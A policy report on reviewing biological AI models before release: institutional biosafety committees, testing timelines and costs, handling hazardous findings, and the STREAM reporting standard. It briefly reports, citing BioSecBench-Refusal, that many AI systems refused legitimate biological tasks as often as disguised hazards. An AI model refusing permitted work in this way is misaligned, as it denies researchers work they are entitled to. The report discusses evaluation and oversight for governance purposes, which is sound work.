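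Two competent committees could read "non-trivial" differently and reach opposite decisions on the same project. Partly for this reason, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective, transparent criteria, and suggests that these could help both human experts and AI systems review proposals. Objective criteria would be at least as useful for reviewing biological models, because reviewers have fewer past cases to guide them.

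There is little evidence on how well individual IBCs perform. The Congressional Research Service finds that institutional safety programmes vary widely with expertise, resources and local culture. It also notes that institutions do not report all their laboratory incidents to outsiders and that no single database collects those they do report. These gaps make it hard to compare committees or show how many accidents they have prevented. Some researchers doubt that anyone can reliably weigh the risks and benefits of enhancing pathogens, because the data are missing and people differ in how much risk they will accept. Others answer that experts in many fields routinely make such assessments with incomplete data.

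### Should universities use them anyway?

The best argument for using IBCs is that one at the developers' own university could see the plan before training, while they could still filter the data. Biologists already know the committee and are used to waiting for its approval. Its members can also ask the developers questions in person, which a national review body can't easily do.

Computer scientists are less likely than biologists to be familiar with IBCs. A machine-learning group that has never handled a virus may never have filled in an IBC form, and may not realise that the committee would be interested in its work. A university that wanted to review models would have to tell its computing departments about the review as well as its biologists, or it would miss some of the developers who know least about biosecurity.

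Critics of the idea point out that IBC members often know little about machine learning. They would need that knowledge to test a model or decide whether someone could restore a filtered ability by fine-tuning, but would need much less of it to decide whether a model needs closer review. A reviewer mainly needs to know about viruses to understand why it might be dangerous to predict which mutations help a virus infect human cells. The committee could also invite a specialist from the university's computer science department, provided that person had no stake in the model. UNT Health's charter already lets its IRE add temporary members when it needs expertise.

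Making the committee independent of the university is harder. At UNT Health, the vice president for research appoints IRE members for one-year terms and has the final say if an appeal can't be resolved. Members may not review a project if they work on it or have a financial or competing interest, and the charter also lists institutional conflicts of interest. These rules are sensible, but nearly all the remaining members still work for a university that benefits from grants, publications and favourable publicity. An IBC's community members have less reason to care about those benefits, but UNT Health leaves them out of its IRE.

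The threat of losing federal funding for up to five years gives a university a strong reason to be careful with laboratory research. It faces no similar penalty for approving the release of a dangerous model. Its biosafety committee might therefore be stricter about an experiment than about an equally risky model, even if every member acted in good faith.

IBCs would also cover only part of the field. A 2023 estimate put about a quarter of US research on human pathogens in the private sector, and the July policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures. A company with no federal grants could release a biological model without consulting any committee. IBCs could still review models from the many developers at universities, but they would miss some of the best-known ones.

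UK Research and Innovation's 2025 statement covers work that uses AI but relies on self-governance, while the US policy carries severe penalties but largely leaves out purely computational work. A funder could combine the broader scope with enforcement by including biological models in its definition of risky research and making review a condition of the grant. That would give the university's committee a clear reason to ask about models and developers a clear reason to answer truthfully.

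## How long would review take, and could small academic labs bear it?

A funder that made review a condition of its grants would have to tell laboratories how long review would take. It would have little basis for an estimate, because there seems to be no published case of an outsider testing a biological AI model before release. The closest evidence comes from tests of general-purpose models and from the rules for dangerous laboratory research.

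### How long existing reviews take

Outside testers of general-purpose models usually get between a few days and three weeks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the periods that developers and testers have disclosed. It is a rough guide, because its compiler used an AI model to find the entries and only spot-checked them, and many tests have no published duration. The table below compares some of its entries with the periods mentioned in official rules and guidance.

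| Review | Time | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's test of Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 working days | Actual |
| METR's test of GPT-4.5 | 7 days | Actual |
| SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 | 8 days | Actual |
| METR's test of GPT-5 | 3 weeks | Actual |
| EU Code of Practice, most evaluations of general-purpose models | At least 20 business days | Recommended |
| US order of June 2026, early government access to AI models | Up to 30 days | Voluntary limit |
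| US review body for dangerous laboratory research | 90 days | Normal maximum |

According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), testers who have one to three weeks, rather than the 20 business days in the EU code, can use existing benchmarks to find obvious problems but usually have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The testing organisation Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. Longer tests can delay a release, however, and the developer may change the model in the meantime, so that the testers end up judging a version nobody will use.

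SecureBio could do a lot of testing on GPT-5.5 in eight days because its tests were ready. They included 322 questions on practical virology and a set of nine tasks in which the model used biological AI tools to design proteins. An assessor of an unusual biological model might first have to spend weeks building a test. SecureBio also finished two weeks before OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 23 April, which left OpenAI some time to respond to the results.

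Competition can shorten these periods. The Decoder relayed a Financial Times report that GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers of the later model o3 had only days. One tester, METR, however, tested o3 for about three weeks.

### Is 30 days enough for a biological model?

Trump and colleagues argue that 30 days, the limit in the June 2026 order, suits software better than biology. They focus on how people use the time while a developer holds a model back. When Anthropic withheld Mythos, it gave the model to about 50 partners, who found more than 10,000 serious flaws in software. The software's owners could start fixing them before anyone else had the model.

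In biology, the equivalent repairs might include updating the software that screens DNA orders, validating a diagnostic test or running a public-health exercise. Trump and colleagues think even assessing a model's risk may take weeks or months. They would therefore tie the end of the delay to finishing a stated task, such as an audit or a screening update, or to documenting why release could go ahead, rather than to a fixed date.

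The argument is plausible, but they give no timings from actual assessments, and a review that takes "weeks" could finish within 30 days. They also treat judging the risk and preparing for it as one task. In a few days, an assessor could run a mutation-scoring model on existing laboratory data and conclude that the model is dangerous, then find that nobody can update the relevant diagnostic test for six months.

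An open-ended delay would be hard on a university group, which has no control over how quickly a screening company updates its software. It would be fairer to give the reviewer a deadline for judging the risk and allow an extension only for a named problem that somebody is working on. Trump and colleagues already want a written account up front of what evidence the developer needs for release and who decides, so adding a deadline would be a small change.

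### Fitting a review into the academic year

Twenty business days is four weeks, slightly longer than the 25 days it took to train DNABERT. A large company can plan for that delay, but if a university group has to wait instead of posting its preprint and weights as soon as they are ready, a rival group may publish first.

Review would disrupt a group's work less if it started after the group submitted its paper. Machine-learning conferences have fixed deadlines and then take months to choose papers. If a group submits its paper but holds back the weights, an assessor could spend four weeks on the model and delay only the release of the weights. If the group has to finish the review before submitting, it could miss the deadline and have to wait months for another suitable conference.

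Funders take months to decide on grants, so a reviewer could read the plan for a model during that time. A 90-day wait at the end of a project would be much harder on a lab, because it would use up about an eighth of a two-year postdoctoral contract. Laboratories would probably lose the least time if a reviewer read the plan early and the finished model needed only a short test.

### What it costs a small group

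Every group would have to spend staff time describing the training data, supplying a working copy of the model and answering the assessor's questions. In a university group, this work will probably fall to the student or postdoc who built the model, who may leave when the project ends.

Many groups would also need advice. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Carter and Butchello (2026) say that a good risk assessment draws on knowledge of how people develop biological weapons, where they get stuck and who might try. Many developers have neither this knowledge nor the resources to get it. Even a US national laboratory described in the report had to arrange its own consultation with biosecurity experts, because there was no established method.

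When OpenAI tested how dangerous its open-weight gpt-oss models could become after harmful fine-tuning, it asked outsiders to review its methods over several weeks rather than repeat the work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure to repeat it. Most biological AI models, by contrast, are small enough to fine-tune on ordinary university computers, but laboratory validation is harder to do cheaply.

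The largest continuing cost may come after the review, if the reviewer recommends managed access. In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Rivera (2025) calls this cost prohibitive for the academic groups that commonly build these models. They would have to pay for servers and build and maintain a user interface, probably without extra money or staff. They would also have to decide which users to trust, which they are not trained to do.

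Six case studies by Carter and Butchello support this. Smaller organisations mentioned hosting fees, legal fees and the staff needed to check users. One small foundation spent significant time and money on licensing agreements, even though it had mostly shared its data with people it already knew. US national laboratories were confident they had the computers, lawyers and procedures they needed.

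Rivera also argues that managed access could hinder science, because researchers who can't download a model's weights may not be able to fine-tune it for their own work or combine it with other tools. He concludes that managed access is not the right control for current biological models, partly because nobody has clearly defined the threats it should prevent. That reason seems weaker for a model that predicts immune escape in a human virus, where the threat is fairly easy to describe. Carter and Butchello add that some hosted models let users fine-tune them, and that hosting can help scientists who lack the skill or computers to run a model themselves.

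Even if servers were free, a junior scientist who agrees to restrict a model may get less credit toward promotion. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees writes that these committees reward publications, open code and open weights, and that most would not give similar credit for a managed-access release.

### A worked example of the workload

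The total amount of work depends on how many models trigger review and what happens to them next. The following figures are assumptions, chosen to show how the total changes:

- There are 1,100 models to consider, slightly fewer than the 1,196 in Epoch AI's database. They cover more than one year of releases.
- A desk assessment, based on documents and conversations with the developers, takes reviewers 40 hours.
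- Full testing takes another 400 hours, including building the tests and writing up the results but not laboratory work.
- A full-time reviewer works 1,600 hours a year.

The closest published figure is the 22 hours that SecureBio's three biologists spent talking with GPT-5.5. It doesn't include the time spent on automated tests, analysis and writing, so it can't confirm the 400-hour assumption.

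| Models that trigger review | Desk assessment only | Desk assessment for all, testing for one in four | Desk assessment and testing for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (11 models) | 440 hours | 1,540 hours | 4,840 hours |
| 3% (33 models) | 1,320 hours | 4,620 hours | 14,520 hours |
| 10% (110 models) | 4,400 hours | 15,400 hours | 48,400 hours |

The work could take from about three months for one reviewer to a year for about 30 people, nearly a third of AISI's staff. Raising the share of models that trigger review from 1% to 10% makes the work ten times larger, however long each review takes.

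But a broad trigger is practical if most reviews end after a desk assessment. On these assumptions, desk assessments of about 110 models take less time than full tests of 11. An unnecessary desk assessment wastes a week of a reviewer's time, which is a much less serious mistake than letting a dangerous model be released with open weights, because nobody can undo that release.

The RAND and CLTR index gives some idea of which row is realistic. It rated 28 tools Red or Amber, about 2.5% of the 1,131 that the team found, but the true share could be higher because it rated only 57 in all. Its shortlist of tools that might have frontier capabilities included almost a third of the 1,131. A trigger that broad would catch about 360 of the 1,100 models here and require some 14,000 hours of desk assessment alone. Small changes in a trigger's wording could therefore affect the workload more than any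 increase in reviewers' speed.

### Making review cheaper

A short questionnaire, like the Dutch Dual-use Quickscan for laboratory research, would let most developers avoid a review. If the form took half an hour per model, 1,100 models would take 550 hours in total, spread over hundreds of groups.

Carter and Butchello suggest factors such a form could ask about, besides how the model could be misused. They are more concerned about a model if its developers trained it on new experimental data, if it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many kinds of organism. A developer could answer these questions without being a biosecurity expert. But a general protein model might get a "yes" on two of them while adding very little risk, so a form that sent every "yes" to a reviewer would have the same problem as the loose trigger. Combining these questions with one about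 human or animal pathogens would be better.

Models that pass the questionnaire would be exempt. Carter and Butchello would put no access restrictions on the lowest-risk models. Rivera wants to define computer-based pathogen research narrowly and require review, before funding and again before release, only for projects that meet the definition. The US government's July 2026 policy did not adopt that idea.

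Exemptions depend on honest answers, so someone should check a sample of the forms, perhaps up to a quarter, as the July policy allows for laboratory research. If 3% of the models triggered review and a reviewer spent two hours each on a quarter of the remaining forms, the checks would take about 530 hours, less than half the time needed for the desk assessments at the same 3% rate.

Shared assessment services would reduce the work involved in testing. Under the 400-hour assumption, every model needs its own tests, but an assessor that had built a test for one model of viral mutations could reuse much of it for the next. A university that reviews one such model every few years would have to start again each time. A shared service would also give small groups access to biosecurity advice before training, when it is most useful.

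OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, but few university groups could afford to do the same. At an assumed $100 an hour, a desk assessment would cost $4,000 and full testing another $40,000. Many grants could cover the desk assessment, but paying for testing would be a serious burden for a small laboratory. If 3% of the 1,100 models triggered review and one in four of those needed testing, the total would be about $460,000, a modest sum for a national funder. The funder might have more trouble finding the equivalent of three full-time specialists than paying them.

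Free hosting would address the cost that worries Rivera most. He recommends that the US Department of Energy's national laboratories expand their computing facilities so that academics can offer high-risk models through managed access. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide free or cheap hosting and to pay for new shared platforms where necessary. All three agree that small laboratories should not have to build managed access themselves, though Rivera disagrees with the other two about how much of it is appropriate now.

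Shared platforms would be expensive to run, and people whom Carter and Butchello interviewed warned that users and developers abroad might have difficulty participating in one run by the US government. Some scientists may also hesitate to identify themselves because they fear their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. A platform run by an international research funder might attract more of them. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has already committed to one for its own tools.

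### Would developers go elsewhere?

Critics of mandatory review can object that it would push development to places with less oversight. A virologist who wanted to avoid a strict biosafety committee would have to find another laboratory, but a model's developers could have a co-author in another country train it or publish the weights. Developers already build these models in many countries. Work could also move from universities to companies that take no federal money.

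Uneven review could have the same effect within one country. If one university cleared models in a week and another took three months, researchers working together at both would have a reason to apply to the first. They would get a faster decision whether its committee was more efficient or just asked fewer questions.

The evidence that review would drive projects abroad is mostly indirect. Rivera describes how other researchers built OpenFold, an open-source recreation of AlphaFold 2, and argues that limits on AlphaFold 3 may lead people to waste time reproducing it too. OpenFold shows that scientists will go to some trouble to replace a tool they can't use freely, but not that they would move a project to another country to avoid a four-week review. Most researchers have jobs, students and grants that tie them to one place, and most of their models would never reach a reviewer if the trigger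 for review were sensible.

The objection that review would drive developers abroad is strongest against a slow review that covers many models, since that would give many harmless projects a reason to leave. It is weaker against a quick questionnaire followed by a free assessment for a few models. The few developers who still left might include some whose models most needed review, which limits any national scheme. Funders could reduce the problem by applying their conditions to every partner in a project, including those abroad. Journals could ask authors in every country the same questions, though often too late to affect an open release.

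## Who should learn of a hazardous finding?

A funder or journal that asks whether a model is dangerous may get an answer that is unsafe to publish. Suppose an assessor confirms that a small university model correctly ranks the mutations that would let a pandemic virus evade immunity. The ranked list is an information hazard that few people would want published. But even if the assessor disclosed only that the model does this well, an attacker would learn which of a thousand or so models to download. Biosecurity specialists call this an attention hazard.

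Withholding details also has a drawback, because outsiders can't tell a careful test from a careless one if the assessor says only that it found nothing serious. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of companies that backed safety claims with flawed or selective evidence. One is Merck, which, according to the paper, obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

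### What each reviewer can keep confidential

Developers of biological AI models can keep almost everything confidential. No law requires a university group to publish or report what its protein model can do, and a company can treat such information as a trade secret.

An independent assessor's freedom to share its findings depends on its contract with the developer and on its own rules. SecureBio withholds material if it appears in BioTIER, a reference set of hazardous requests, or if the people it consults in universities, civil society and government consider it hazardous. It reports only overall scores to the developer, so that the company can't tune a model to particular tasks.

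A government institute can classify a finding. Freedom-of-information laws in Britain and the United States exempt national security information and commercial secrets, and these exemptions could cover most of what a biological evaluation produces. Ministers and legislators can still demand answers, though often in private.

Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) have to be the most open of the four. For meetings since 1 June 2025, NIH expects institutions to post the minutes publicly as soon as they have approved them and made any allowable redactions, according to Florida Atlantic University's *IBC Meeting Minutes*. NIH also publishes the names and roles of committee members. WCG, which provides services to these committees, posted its clients' minutes on its own website until NIH told it that each institution must use its own, according to WCG's *Posting of IBC Meeting Minutes on an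 Institutional Website* (2026).

The permitted grounds for redaction do not obviously cover a dangerous model. CITI Program, which trains research staff, lists privacy and proprietary concerns, but not threats to public health. Howard University's *IBC Meeting Minutes* says that the university also redacts what its committee and compliance office consider "sensitive", which could include a hazardous finding. A university that asked its IBC to review models would want NIH to decide first whether such findings can be redacted. Otherwise, the committee might have to either break a transparency rule or publish information that could lead people to a dangerous tool.

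The university could instead send the sensitive part to its institutional review entity (IRE), if the IRE meets in private, as UNT Health's does. This would protect the finding but remove the only form of review that outsiders can routinely read about.

Universities also struggle to keep findings secret, because many refuse research they can't publish. Since 1985, US policy has been to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to classify it where national security requires control. US export rules also exempt fundamental research that scientists are free to publish. If a university accepts limits on publication, it may lose that exemption and need a licence to share the work with foreign students. The person who found the problem may also be a doctoral student who needs to include it in a thesis. A university can therefore delay publication for a few months much more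 easily than it can keep a finding secret for years.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted a paper on H5N1 bird flu to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to Nature. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Each group had produced a virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people.

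NIH had funded both projects, and the US government asked its biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB, for advice. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

The board could only advise, and the journals would decide what to print. Science's editors said they would consider leaving out details if the government created a system for sharing them with responsible scientists who needed them. No such system existed. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) convened a meeting, mostly of influenza and public health specialists. The participants favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, and doubted that anyone could set up a workable system for restricted access quickly enough.

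The board reviewed revised versions of both papers in March. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. The majority thought the revised papers did not appear to enable immediate misuse and that knowledge of the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains. The government had also just adopted a new policy for overseeing such research. The US health department accepted the advice, and the papers appeared in May and June 2012.

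The argument for openness only partly explains why the board supported publication. The papers had changed, and the board had new evidence, including a classified briefing that outsiders could not assess. Publishing only part of the work would also have required a system for giving access to the rest, which nobody had built. Six members who had read the same confidential text as their colleagues still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, so giving experts full access does not guarantee that they will agree.

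The review also came very late. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011, so the attention hazard already existed when the board first gave its advice. The viruses were still in secure laboratories, but if developers release a biological AI model's weights before a reviewer first sees the model, there may be nothing left to withhold.

### The 2025 screening study

In a later study led from Microsoft, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues found a weakness in the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. They warned screening companies and US officials before telling the public. After the warning, they worked with the software's makers on repairs. They posted a preprint in December 2024, and Science published the study in October 2025.

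The published paper left out the most sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation that works on DNA screening, controls access to them. The authors sorted the material into tiers by how hazardous it was. Applicants have to say who they are, where they work and what they want to do with the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts considers each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The arrangement allows the restrictions to be loosened if the material becomes less dangerous, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue.

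This was close to the system that Science's editors had wanted in 2012. It lets qualified scientists check the work without giving everyone the means to misuse it. But IBBIS is not fully independent of the study, since one of its staff was a co-author. Several other co-authors worked for companies that make or screen DNA, so they knew how to repair the software but also had an interest in how serious the weakness looked. Outside researchers who obtain the data can help correct for that.

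Trump and colleagues take the study as evidence that early warning can strengthen a defence when the defenders also have something to test against. But the conditions were unusually good, because a fairly small number of companies could make the repair, and could do so in software. A finding about immune escape might require a new vaccine, which perhaps nobody could supply before the model's planned release.

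### What outsiders can still verify

Current arrangements for handling sensitive findings leave outsiders with very different amounts to check.

| Arrangement | Who sees the full finding | What an outsider can verify | What an outsider must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified benchmark | Officials and others with clearance | That the process exists, and any decision officials announce | The test, the score and the reasoning |
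| Redacted report with an outside reader | The developer and the reader | The published argument, and whether the reader accepts it | The evidence behind the redactions |
| Restricted test set | The test's authors and approved users | The size of the test, the scoring, a few examples and the overall results | That the hidden questions are sound |
| STREAM-compliant report | The developer, and a third party for anything withheld | How the developer tested the model and reached its conclusion | That the description is accurate |
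| Tiered access, as in the 2025 study | Approved applicants | The published results, and the data if approved | That the gatekeeper decides fairly |

Classification protects a finding best but leaves outsiders the least to check. The cyber benchmark under the June 2026 order is the current example. Trump and colleagues doubt that a voluntary, partly classified process would be enough for biology. They want officials to publish at least summary results, the categories that trigger concern and the rules on conflicts of interest. Classification would also be awkward for a university group, because the scientists who built the model would probably lack clearance. Officials might tell them their model had failed but be unable to explain why, which would make the problem hard to fix.

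Redacted reports let the public read a developer's argument, but the gaps can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that the internal version has more detail on proprietary matters, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses. These omissions are reasonable, but such a general notice doesn't tell readers whether a particular omission protects the public or the company. California's frontier AI law requires developers to describe and justify their redactions, as far as they safely can, and to keep the full text for five years. A funder could set the same condition for biological models, which the law doesn't cover.

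An outside reader can catch errors that the public cannot notice. Anthropic's argument that its model could not automate research relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and the company reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. METR learned by corresponding with Anthropic that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside the report. It did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out its non-public evidence, so the public still had to trust the company's judgment on that.

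SecureBio read the full biological section of the same report. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of its non-public chemical and biological evidence for that later model. The reviewers wanted one because the company's judgement relied largely on subjective evidence.

With a restricted test set, the questions stay private but the scores are published. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes three laboratory-related tasks for AI agents and withholds the prompt for the most sensitive one. It still gives the scoring method and results for that task, on which 13 biologists averaged 22% and the best model scored 78%. Without the prompt, readers can't judge whether its wording favoured the models or the biologists. The results also show which models refused the task and which attempted it. Safety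 teams need that information, but it would also help an attacker choose a model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the attention hazard and judge that the benefits outweigh it.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents refuse dangerous biological work and accept legitimate work. Only two of its 107 tasks are public. Its main result, that many systems refused legitimate tasks at least as often as disguised hazards, depends on whether the "legitimate" tasks were in fact legitimate. An outsider can judge this for one public task, but for the rest has to trust the 14 experts who wrote them. Secrecy limits the spread of hazardous information and keeps developers from training their models on the questions. According to AISI, Canada's AI safety institute recommends withholding sensitive datasets for both reasons, while stating clearly what a test was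 for and how it worked.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its first version has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. McCaslin and colleagues refined the criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A developer's report gets one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

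The criteria cover a test from its purpose to the decision it informed. The developer states which threat the test concerns and what score would suggest that the model has or lacks a capability of concern. It gives the number of questions, an example question, the exact model version and the safeguards that were active. It compares the score with human performance or explains why that comparison would be unhelpful. It also states what it concluded, what evidence would have changed that conclusion and how long its staff had to consider the results before release.

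STREAM also lets a developer omit hazardous details without losing points if the developer gives them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and includes that party's statement about them in the report. The developer can black out the pathogen and the procedure in an example question, as long as readers can still see how hard the task was. STREAM also recommends setting thresholds before the test and registering them with a credible outsider. This would be valuable when the results are secret, because the developer could not quietly raise the threshold after a bad score.

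The standard measures only the quality of the reporting. A developer could meet every criterion with a poor test and a dangerous model if it described both fully. Full reporting is still useful because it lets readers see that the test was poor. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available. Each report included useful details that the other two lacked, so all three companies could have published more.

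Those are general-purpose models, and some of the criteria would need changing for a biological AI model. A comparison with human experts means little for a model that scores thousands of mutations in a minute, so the developer would compare it with existing tools instead. McCaslin and colleagues warn that such comparisons can hide a gradual rise in danger. Most of the other criteria would also suit biological models, and a small laboratory could meet many of them by writing a few sentences.

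### Who must be told so that defences improve

A hazardous finding does little good if only the reviewer and the developer know about it. Trump and colleagues list others who could use it to reduce the danger, including DNA-screening teams, diagnostic laboratories, public health agencies, agricultural authorities and scientists in the regions where an outbreak would do most harm. They want access to depend on a person's role and competence, not on government connections or the prestige of an institution.

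The H5N1 case supports informing the affected regions as well. Fouchier's group had started from a virus isolated in Indonesia, and countries with poultry outbreaks had the most immediate use for a list of mutations to watch for. If only American and Dutch officials had seen the details, the people best placed to spot such a virus would not have had that list.

But every additional recipient could leak the finding, so it makes sense to give each group only what it can use. A screening company needs sequences to test its software against. A vaccine developer might need the predicted variants. The builders of a similar model need to know which training data produced the hazardous ability, but they don't need the model's outputs. A health ministry may need only an estimate of how serious the problem is and how soon the model will be public.

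The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three levels of disclosure for general-purpose models. Developers would publish the research question, general method, main findings and limitations of a study. They would share full threat models and detailed methods with trusted experts, other developers and government agencies. They would disclose specific weaknesses in a model only to those who need them to make a decision, until the developer has fixed the problem or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed.

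The forum's time limit is sensible for a hosted model, because the company can repair it. It works less well for a biological AI model with open weights, because every downloaded copy keeps the weakness. For open models, the restriction should last until the outside defences are ready, and someone would have to check their progress.

The tiers can also change with the result. Some experts told the forum that a developer should publish more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim. If the model crosses a danger threshold, the developer might publish little beyond the overall level of risk. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but together they could reveal a dangerous result, because readers used to ten pages of detail will notice when a developer publishes one paragraph. A developer could reduce this problem by deciding before the test how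 much it will publish and keeping the public part similar whatever the result.

Working out who can be trusted with what information takes time. In 2012 the government had a few months to create a system for sharing two papers, and it failed to do so. For the 2025 study, an existing organisation could do the job. A funder that plans to review biological AI models should therefore settle the list of recipients and the access rules before the first hazardous finding.

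### When a reviewer and a developer disagree about publishing

A reviewer may want to publish findings that the developer would prefer to keep private. METR reviewed Anthropic's report under a nondisclosure agreement that let the company remove sensitive information or veto publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR published its criticisms in full. METR says it wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

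Two other terms in that agreement made a veto less attractive. METR could say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so readers would have noticed if no review appeared. It could also indicate whether Anthropic had redacted anything. Neither term reveals anything hazardous, and any assessor of a biological AI model could ask for both. SecureBio's rules go further and give the developer no veto over unfavourable results. STREAM recommends that developers report notable disagreements about how to interpret the results. Letting the assessor describe the disagreement would be better, because a developer may not describe its critic's position fairly.

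The opposite dispute is more dangerous. A developer may want to publish a paper or release a model's weights when the reviewer thinks some or all of it should stay private. The NSABB could only advise in 2012, but the Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to Science. He objected but applied, and the government granted the licence in April. Most reviewers of biological AI models have no comparable power, and neither do journals.

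A funder could fill part of this gap by requiring the developer and the assessor to agree on terms before testing starts. The terms would name a third party to settle disputes, because neither side should judge its own case. The hazardous details and the weights would stay private during a dispute. The decision should also have a deadline. Trump and colleagues warn that a developer can use a pause to protect itself from competition or liability, and a cautious official could also delay a decision indefinitely.

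The assessor should normally be able to say publicly what it examined, whether it had enough access and whether it agrees with the developer's conclusion. For an unreleased model, this information would be of very little use to an attacker. If the weights are already public, naming the model could lead people to download it, so the assessor might first tell only the funder and the people responsible for defences, and name the model publicly once they have had time to act.

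## How do proposed schemes divide the work among the reviewers?

An assessor and a developer can agree on terms in advance only if somebody has already decided who tests the model, who judges the result and who can delay the release. Researchers, think tanks and members of the US Congress have proposed ways to divide these roles. The proposals differ most on whether review should come before or after training, and on whether anyone except the developer should be able to block a release.

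To see how the proposals would work in practice, suppose a university group plans a model that predicts which mutations let several human respiratory viruses escape immunity. Vaccine designers want the model. The group will train it on public viral genomes and published laboratory measurements, using computers its department already owns. A national research funder is paying for the work, and the group wants to post the weights on the same day as the paper.

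### Reviewing the plan before training

Hanke and colleagues would start their risk–benefit review while the project is still a proposal. The review has five components: a trigger, a risk review, a benefit review, a step that combines the two, and measures to reduce the risk.

A plan triggers review if its developers can reasonably expect the model to have a capability of concern. Developers should assume they will succeed in building what they set out to build. The university group's model clearly qualifies because its whole purpose is to predict immune escape, which experts have ranked among the most worrying capabilities.

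Sensitive training data would also trigger review, whatever the model is for. Researchers have proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, which rank datasets from 0 to 4 by how much they could help a model gain abilities relevant to misuse. Any data at level 1 or above would require review. Checking a dataset against a list takes less judgement than predicting what a model will do, but experts still have to define the levels in more detail. Until they do, the group could not be sure where its laboratory measurements belong.

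In a university, the lead scientist would start the review with help from an institutional board. A company would have an ethics board and written rules on which projects need review. A funder could start a review from a grant application. Funders have the most leverage, but Hanke and colleagues warn that funders may lack their own reviewers. Several funders have already promised biosecurity reviews before they award money, under a compact run by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), but the compact's recent guidance did not yet cover computational work.

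The reviewers would give the group's plan a risk score, which would be higher for more severe capabilities, a wider range of pathogens, a greater chance of success, and larger or more sensitive datasets. This model would score high on severity and fairly high on range. Its public training data would lower the score slightly, because other people could build a similar model from the same data, whereas a model trained on exclusive data might offer an attacker something new. The plan to release open weights would raise the score again.

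For the benefit review, the group would name a near-term use in public health, such as faster vaccine updates, and explain how and when the model would contribute to it. Reviewers would also ask whether the group could get the same benefit without the worrying capability. Here it probably couldn't, because vaccine designers want to know exactly which mutations escape.

The reviewers would then combine the two scores with any considerations that can't be scored. Hanke and colleagues leave the weights and cut-offs to future expert working groups. Until the groups set them, two boards could reach opposite conclusions about the same plan.

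Finally, the reviewers would recommend measures in proportion to the risk. For this model, they might suggest managed access or a trusted research environment, which is a secure online workspace where outside scientists can run a model without downloading it and a custodian checks their results before any are taken out. As a last resort, the reviewers could recommend that the group not build the model.

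Hanke and colleagues want the process to be voluntary at first and, if it proves workable, compulsory for models that could cause pandemic-level harm. During the voluntary phase, the university board could not stop the group from posting its weights unless the university or the funder had required it to comply. The proposal also doesn't name anyone to check, a year or two later, that the group did what it agreed to.

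### Requiring an evaluation of the finished model

Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in 2024 to put the decision into law. A US federal agency could require an independent evaluation of certain models before release and impose safety measures if needed, whoever had paid for the research. They would begin with two kinds of model:

- those trained with very large computing resources, for example more than 10^26 operations, on very large quantities of biological sequence or structure data
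- those trained with less computing power on especially sensitive data that are not widely accessible, such as new data linking a virus's genes to its capacity for pandemic spread.

The university group's model fits neither description, because it is far too small for the computing threshold and its training data are public. A law with these criteria would therefore let the group release the weights without any evaluation, even though Bloomfield and colleagues list immune evasion among the abilities that evaluators should test for. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools (2023)* had warned that rules designed for large language models may be less effective for biological tools.

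The outcome could change if a partner laboratory gave the group unpublished measurements of how mutations affect immune escape. Independent evaluators would then test the finished model against thresholds officials had set beforehand. The agency would favour openness by default, but it could restrict access or require the group to keep the weights on a server, and the group could not overrule it.

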